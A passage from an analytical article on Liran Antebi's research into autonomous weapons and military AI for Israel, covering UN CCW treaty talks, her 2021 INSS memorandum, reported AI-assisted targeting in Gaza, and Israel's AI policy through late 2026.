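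The reply about programming works only if engineers can turn legal judgments into instructions, which is the point in dispute. The reply about empty battlefields is a good objection to a total ban, but it also suggests a compromise. A treaty could allow autonomous weapons against incoming missiles, or at sea far from civilian ships, and prohibit those that target people. Antebi herself noted that Iron Dome, Israel's rocket defense system, faces little opposition because it does not attack humans.

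The 2019 paper describes the problem of accountability but does not solve it. Antebi's paper on the talks reports the answer Israel's diplomats gave in Geneva in April 2018. They rejected the idea that a weapon "decides" anything and said the commander is responsible for using it lawfully. This identifies someone to blame, but it may be unfair to convict a commander for an error that nobody could have predicted.

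### Antebi's advice to Israel

In the 2018 paper on the talks, Antebi advised Israel to keep as much freedom of action as it could. She argued that it had no incentive to support a preemptive ban, since it faced constant threats, made these weapons and might have to obey rules that did not bind enemies such as Iran. Because Israel's international position was weak, she recommended that it work with states that had similar interests, including the United States, Britain, India and South Korea, rather than stand alone against most of the CCW's members. She added that if the United States or Russia withdrew from the effort to regulate, that could help Israel withdraw too.

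This was a more defensive approach than the 2013 forecast's advice to help write treaties. She also urged Israel to obey the laws of war strictly, be as open as possible and consider publishing rules for autonomous weapons, like those of the US Defense Department. Such rules would guide Israeli companies and commanders and show other countries that Israel took the risks seriously. Rules copied from the American directive, however, would not require a person to approve each attack.

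Four years earlier she had been much more critical of the American rules. In *Controlling Robots* she wrote that the US directive "creates an appearance of restriction" and warned that such voluntary limits could delay a real solution. In 2018 she thought national rules were more likely to do good than an international agreement, which looked hard to achieve. She may have become more pessimistic about the talks, or may have been judging by Israel's interests instead of the world's. She also noted that Israel could cancel its own rules if it needed to. That option makes the rules easier for a government to accept, but gives other countries less reason to trust them.

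### The international panel and human control

Antebi also took part in the International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons, a group of experts from several countries and disciplines. The German Institute for International and Security Affairs in Berlin set up the panel in 2017, with support from Germany's Foreign Office, to provide the CCW talks with research and recommendations.

The panel recommended that states build regulation around human control over the use of force. It said that operators must understand the situation in which a weapon will act and be able to intervene, and that engineers must design the weapon, and armies organize its use, to make this possible. This approach avoids some of the dispute over definitions, because states can agree on what people must do without first agreeing on which machines count as autonomous.

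The INSS papers partly support the same principle. In 2018 Antebi wrote that most leading countries wanted human involvement in life-and-death decisions, and that Israel supported keeping human judgment in the operation of these weapons. She differed from the panel's approach mainly on the legal consequences, advising Israel not to accept restrictions beyond existing international law. A person can believe that armies should keep control of their weapons and still think a treaty is the wrong way to ensure it. The panel published its reports jointly, so they do not show how far each member agreed with every recommendation.

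Israel's official idea of human judgment is also looser than the panel's idea of control. Israel's diplomats told the expert group in a 2019 statement, *CCW GGE on Emerging Technologies*, that human judgment would always be part of the process because people design and program the weapons. By that standard, even a weapon that nobody can stop after launch involves human judgment. The panel's emphasis on intervention would rule out at least some such weapons.

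### The UN talks in late 2026

The CCW's members met in Geneva for a review conference beginning November 16, 2026, and failed to open negotiations on binding rules. More than 100 states wanted a new law, and a group of seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed negotiating a treaty within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which relays a Guardian report. But the convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single government can block a decision.

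Løvold (2026) wrote in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia would not accept the word "negotiate" in the final report. After an all-night session, the conference agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument." The Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun reported in *No Agreement to Open Negotiations on Binding Rules for Autonomous Weapons* (2026) that work on the text will continue until 2028 and that the expert group is to recommend whether it should be legally binding.

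Israel, Russia and the United States opposed a binding treaty, according to *UN Robot Arms Talks Collapse, No Binding Treaty Until 2028* (Mills, 2026), an article on a small AI news site. This is consistent with Israel's 2024 submission to the UN, in which it argued that existing international law applies and that the discussion should stay in a forum that decides by consensus. The consensus rule also lets Israel block an agreement. Israel's position resembles Antebi's advice, but its diplomats had already set out the main points in April 2018, six months before her paper appeared.

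The outcome supports her prediction that major powers would prevent an effective agreement, but it does not show that agreement is impossible. Under a consensus rule, a single state can block a treaty, so the lack of a treaty is weak evidence of how many states would sign one. Human Rights Watch (2021) had already raised the option of moving negotiations outside the CCW.

Supporters of a ban on land mines took that route in the 1990s. The United States, Russia, China and Israel never joined their treaty, but most countries did, and many destroyed their stocks. Finland, Poland and the Baltic states have since left it because they fear Russia.

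A treaty on autonomous weapons could affect Israel's drone trade even if Israel did not join it. Foreign reports that Antebi cited in 2018 list Germany, India and South Korea among the buyers of Israeli loitering munitions. If customers like these accepted a ban that covered the Harop, one of these munitions, Israel could lose sales.

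## The 2021 memorandum on AI and Israel's later AI policy

In *Artificial Intelligence and National Security in Israel*, which INSS published in February 2021, Antebi turned from drones and autonomous weapons to AI as a whole. Armies also use AI to sort intelligence, plan supplies and defend computer networks. She wrote the memorandum to explain the technology to commanders and officials who knew little about it and to recommend policy.

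In *Artificial Intelligence and Policy*, published by INSS a year earlier, Antebi and her research assistant Inbar Dolinko surveyed existing work on the subject. They found that Israel had roughly 950 to 1,150 AI startups but relatively little research on AI policy. They divided the main studies, most of them American, into those that warned of great dangers and those that urged investment to gain a leading position. The memorandum covers both the dangers and the need for investment, but emphasizes investment more.

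### The expert committee

Antebi worked with a committee that INSS convened in 2019. Its members discussed the memorandum's subjects, helped compile its list of challenges and shaped its recommendations. Dolinko managed the committee's work and, Antebi writes, "greatly influenced the nature and content" of the text. Antebi also used policy documents, academic studies and interviews.

Antebi thanks twelve people as members. Four held posts in the military or government: the chief data officer of the IDF's telecommunications branch, the head of AI at the Defense Ministry's research directorate, an official from the Ministry of Intelligence, and the head of a data science group in the Prime Minister's Office, whom she calls only "Mr. Tal." Three more held senior reserve ranks. Two worked in the private AI sector, one at Tel Aviv University, and two at INSS.

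Such a group can identify what obstructs AI inside the security services because its members dealt with the obstacles at work. Outsiders would struggle to learn, for example, that agencies sometimes erase sensor recordings because storage is expensive. The agencies also withhold algorithms from one another because they fear someone could reconstruct the secret data behind them.

The committee is a weaker authority on how much Israel should spend on AI, because several members led units that stood to gain from a larger budget. None of the members' listed posts is in international law, ethics or human rights, which is a serious gap for advice that covers weapons. The recommendations appear without votes or dissents, so readers cannot tell whether industry members agreed with the officers.

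### The working definition of AI

Antebi wanted a definition of AI short enough for decision makers. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky had defined AI as the science of making machines do things that would require intelligence in a person, but researchers disagree about what intelligence is. An American defense budget law contained five descriptions, which she considered too long and technical. She preferred the definition used by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, which was a "programmed ability to process information," although taken literally this also includes pocket calculators.

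Antebi defined AI as the use of computers and information systems either to generate new knowledge or to act in a way that "appears intelligent." This definition covers both older programs that follow rules written by experts and programs that learn from data.

The definition is adequate for a general guide but would cause trouble in a law. The phrase "appears intelligent" repeats the word she had objected to in Minsky's version, and a spreadsheet that totals last month's fuel use also creates new knowledge. An agency that had to supervise every AI system would need a narrower test.

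### The case for AI as a national security asset

Antebi's argument starts from the fact that Israel has a small population compared with its adversaries and, apart from some gas, few natural resources. A large and productive population has traditionally made a country stronger, but Antebi expects AI to help smaller countries compensate. For instance, if software picks out the few relevant minutes from a day of drone video, one analyst can do the work of many.

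Israel has unusually close ties between its army, industry and universities. Young people gain experience in technical units such as Unit 8200, part of military intelligence, and many then join or found companies. Reserve duty brings them back to the army, so knowledge moves both ways between the army and industry. Distances are also short, whereas Silicon Valley is on the opposite side of the country from Washington. The number of Israeli companies working on AI rose from 512 in 2014 to 1,150 in 2018.

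Besides drones, she recommended combining AI with cybersecurity, another field in which Israel was already strong and AI could act as a power multiplier. Software can respond to an intrusion faster than a person can.

The IDF had once led technological development while companies adopted the results, but Antebi notes that with AI the companies were ahead. Speakers at an INSS conference in July 2023 went further, saying that neither the IDF nor Unit 8200 was at the forefront of AI, and that the army did not train AI specialists for civilian industry the way it trained cybersecurity specialists (INSS, 2023). Close ties between the army and companies remain useful, but now mainly because they help the army learn from companies.

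### Does Israel have an advantage in AI?

The memorandum is inconsistent about whether Israel has an advantage in AI. In chapter nine, Antebi writes that Israel "does not seem to have any special advantages" in AI, although it has a relative advantage in areas such as big data and hardware. In chapter twelve, she writes that Israel "currently has a relative advantage in the field of AI." The claimed advantage in hardware is also hard to reconcile with chapter eleven, which describes a shortage of servers and the lack of a national AI infrastructure.

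Antebi may have been referring to different things. Israel had many skilled people and startups, the basis for the claim in chapter twelve, but was short of computing power and government investment.

Later figures fit this explanation. The Israel Innovation Authority's *Strengthening the Global Leadership of Israeli High-Tech in the Age of AI* (2026), a draft strategy from the state agency that funds technology companies, puts Israel first in the world in AI talent per capita and among the top five countries for founding AI companies. Yet in the Tortoise index, a ranking of national AI capabilities, Israel was only 47th for government strategy in 2023, though it rose to 14th in 2025. Its overall rank fell from fifth in 2021 to ninth in 2024, then recovered to seventh in 2025.

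Per capita figures make a small country look stronger in AI than it is, because training a large model takes the same number of chips whatever the country's population. The Innovation Authority concluded that Israel should not try to match the United States or China in size and should seek leadership "where excellence outweighs scale." This resembles Antebi's advice to combine AI with existing strengths. The cautious statement in chapter nine is therefore the better guide to policy, since a country that believes it leads the whole field may spread its money too thinly.

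The Jerusalem Post reported that the IDF's chief of staff, Eyal Zamir, warned that AI "allows enemies to narrow tech gaps" with Israel.

### The risks and a rule for trusting machines

Of the many problems Antebi lists, three matter especially for the use of force. One is that many AI systems are "black boxes," which give a result without the reasons for it. A program trained on thousands of photographs might label a van as a rocket launcher because of its shape, its color or the road it is on, and an officer who sees only the label cannot tell which.

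Armies may also adopt systems before they understand how to control them. A system that seems safe by itself could have dangerous effects when it meets an enemy's system trained on different data. The security services collect most of their data in quiet periods, so those data may be a poor guide to the next war.

The most extreme danger is "hyperwar," in which machines act too fast for people to follow or control events. For example, if one side's air defenses misclassified a radar signal as an attack and fired, and the other side's machines fired back within a second, the leaders of both countries might learn of the war only after it had begun.

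Antebi nevertheless rejects the idea that armies should use only systems they can fully explain. She argues that because people also make serious mistakes, it is better to rely on a machine that is statistically less likely to err, unless there is a moral or legal decision not to. She also writes that systems that use lethal force need some human involvement. Under these principles, an army could trust an unexplained forecast of when an engine will fail, but could not let a program order a strike alone.

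This rule requires counting different kinds of errors. A targeting program that misses few militants may wrongly mark many civilians as militants. Someone must decide how much worse one kind of error is than the other before anyone can call the program more accurate than a person.

### AI-assisted targeting in Gaza

Antebi told the Calcalist conference that the IDF had produced 200 targets in 12 days in May 2021 instead of in a year, an increase in speed of about thirtyfold. She said this showed "the power of the capability." Aviv Kochavi, the IDF chief of staff at the time, later gave very different figures of 100 targets a day, compared with 50 a year in the past. Antebi and Kochavi probably counted different things as targets, and neither gave an error rate.

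A faster system can also make more mistakes even if its error rate is lower. Suppose analysts get 10 percent of targets wrong and the machine gets 5 percent wrong. In 12 days, analysts working at the old pace would produce six or seven targets, with fewer than one wrong on average, while the machine would produce 200, with about 10 wrong. Antebi's rule favors the machine here, but an army using it would make many more mistaken attacks if it struck every target.

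The main defense of such systems is that people still make the decisions. The IDF says they help analysts bring information together, and that analysts must check each target independently. Software may also detect things a tired analyst would miss, such as signs that a family is still in a building. Without these systems, an army at war would still carry out strikes, perhaps with worse information. These are good arguments if the human checks are thorough.

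In April 2024, the magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call published an investigation of Lavender, a system that rates how likely a person is to belong to an armed group. It was based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said that early in the war in Gaza, Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that a sample check had found errors in about 10 percent of cases. One officer described spending 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

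The IDF denied using AI to identify people as terrorists and called Lavender a database for comparing intelligence sources. The critics' evidence comes from anonymous officers, the denial comes from the army that used the system, and the records that could settle the dispute are not public. The investigation concerns the war that began in 2023, so it can't show how accurate the IDF's targeting was in 2021.

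According to the same officers, the army permitted the deaths of up to 15 or 20 civilians in a strike on a junior militant. People set that limit, and even a list without errors would not have prevented those deaths. It is therefore hard to separate AI's part in the civilian toll. The Gaza Health Ministry has counted more than 70,000 deaths in the war, but it does not separate civilians from fighters or record which strikes involved AI.

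Without reliable error rates, Antebi's rule does not justify preferring the machine in targeting. Her requirement of human involvement would apply even if the machine proved more accurate, and a 20-second check would meet it only formally.

### The recommendations and Israeli policy by late 2026

Chapter twelve contains about 40 recommendations, and Antebi calls infrastructure and staff the "burning issues." The chief proposals were:

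- a national AI strategy and a body to manage it
- computing infrastructure with a continuing budget
- shared training and career paths for AI staff in the security services
- a code of ethics, and a decision on which systems must keep human supervision

The list contains no costs or deadlines. It also leaves the hardest choice, which fields Israel should give up, to a future AI authority.

The Defense Ministry created a dedicated AI body before the civilian government did. It announced the plan in February 2023 (Israel Ministry of Defense, *New IMoD Directorate will be Established to Lead Israel's Revolution in AI*, 2023) and opened the AI and Autonomy Administration on December 31, 2024. According to Israel Ministry of Defense's *Israel MOD Establishes AI and Autonomy Administration* (2025), the administration leads research and development for all branches of the military and brings together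 experts from the army, universities, arms companies and startups. Antebi had recommended common working arrangements among nearly the same groups.

The IDF's planned branch for unmanned systems and AI would be a second military body. It was due to open by early December 2026, according to Calcalist's *IDF to create new branch for AI and autonomous warfare*. At the start of that month, Sky News Arabia reported that the army was still setting it up.

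Civilian policy moved more slowly. Speakers at the 2023 conference still complained that Israel lacked AI infrastructure and that security agencies were developing similar systems separately, as Antebi had warned in 2021. Israel had a National AI Directorate in the Prime Minister's Office by April 2026, and the government approved a national program on June 16.

Israel National News' *Govt. approves National Artificial Intelligence Program* (2026) lists 100,000 processors, a national quantum computer, and AI training from schools to the labor market among the program's aims. The Jerusalem Post's *Benjamin Netanyahu introduces National AI Program, seeks to make Israel global superpower* reported that the prime minister launched the program in August and promised to repeat Israel's success in cyber. Antebi had made the same comparison more specifically. She wanted a national body and a multi-year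 program for AI like those Israel already had for cyber.

The program also includes an institute to connect government, universities, industry and investors. It began work in November with nine national challenges, including health, education and national resilience, according to i24NEWS's *Israel’s AI chief* (2026).

Money is the main weakness. An August analysis in The Jerusalem Post, *From supercomputers to quantum tech, Israel's AI strategy remains fragmented*, found no itemized budget and no disclosed price for the processors. An earlier proposal by Jacob Nagel, a reserve general who led a national committee on AI, would have cost NIS 25 billion over five years, including NIS 18 billion for a supercomputer with 60,000 Nvidia chips. By comparison, the Israel Innovation Authority put the state's earlier investment in AI research and development infrastructure at about NIS 1 billion.

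The directorate's head has promised advanced computing power under Israeli control by 2027, according to JNS's *Israel aims to lead next phase of AI revolution, PMO official says*. Even if it arrives, it may not solve the problem Antebi described. She wanted infrastructure the security services could use for classified information, which they can't put on commercial networks. Computing power for companies and universities would help the services only if some of it were on secure networks.

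Staff shortages are also likely to persist. The government wants to bring 100 scientists back to Israel, but by August only three had agreed. Broader training will increase the supply of specialists, but the army must still compete with companies that pay more. Antebi proposed that the security services coordinate roles, transfers and incentives so that specialists could build careers across several agencies. Speakers at the 2023 conference still described the difficulty of moving between agencies as an obstacle.

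Israel has done more on international cooperation. Antebi had advised it to join or lead an international AI coalition, and Israel was among the first members of Pax Silica, an alliance concerned with access to chips and other AI resources. Israel has also issued a joint declaration on AI with the United States.

The advice on ethics is the hardest to match with a public decision. When the Defense Ministry opened its AI administration, its leaders promised better performance, fewer casualties and faster operations, but did not mention a code of ethics or rules for human supervision. In March 2026, Hadas Lorber's *The Pentagon's AI-First Doctrine and Its Implications for Modern Warfare*, published by INSS, still listed governance frameworks for military AI among Israel's tasks. The IDF may have such rules in classified orders, but outsiders cannot check whether they are adequate.

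### The evidence of Antebi's influence

Several of these measures resemble the memorandum's recommendations, but other people had already made its central proposal. Antebi and Dolinko noted in their 2020 review that Netanyahu had appointed a committee under Isaac Ben-Israel and Eviatar Matania to design a national AI program. The committee's report appeared in September 2020, five months before the memorandum, and gave similar advice. The committee aimed to place Israel among the world's top five countries in AI. *Military Artificial Intelligence and Israel's National Security* (2022), a study from the Singapore research school RSIS, later described this as Israel's own ambition. Antebi herself mentions that discussions about an AI authority were already under way.

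Direct evidence that the memorandum or Antebi influenced policy could be a government decision that cites the memorandum, a parliamentary hearing at which her testimony changed a proposal, or a seat on a committee that drafted policy. Public accounts of the main decisions credit others. Israel's Ministry of Defense says that Zamir, then its director general, initiated its AI administration, and The Jerusalem Post connects the national directorate to the recommendations of Nagel's committee. INSS, which published the memorandum, listed it as further reading after its 2023 conference, but this does not show that the government used it.

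The expert committee is the most plausible channel for any influence Antebi had on later policy. One of its members headed AI at the Defense Ministry's research directorate, where the ministry later placed its AI administration. That official may have taken the committee's ideas back to the ministry or brought the ministry's existing plans to the committee. Another member worked at Tel Aviv University's Yuval Ne'eman Workshop, which Ben-Israel headed. Antebi may have influenced the policy, but the similar recommendations don't prove it, because in such a small circle they can come from shared conversations.
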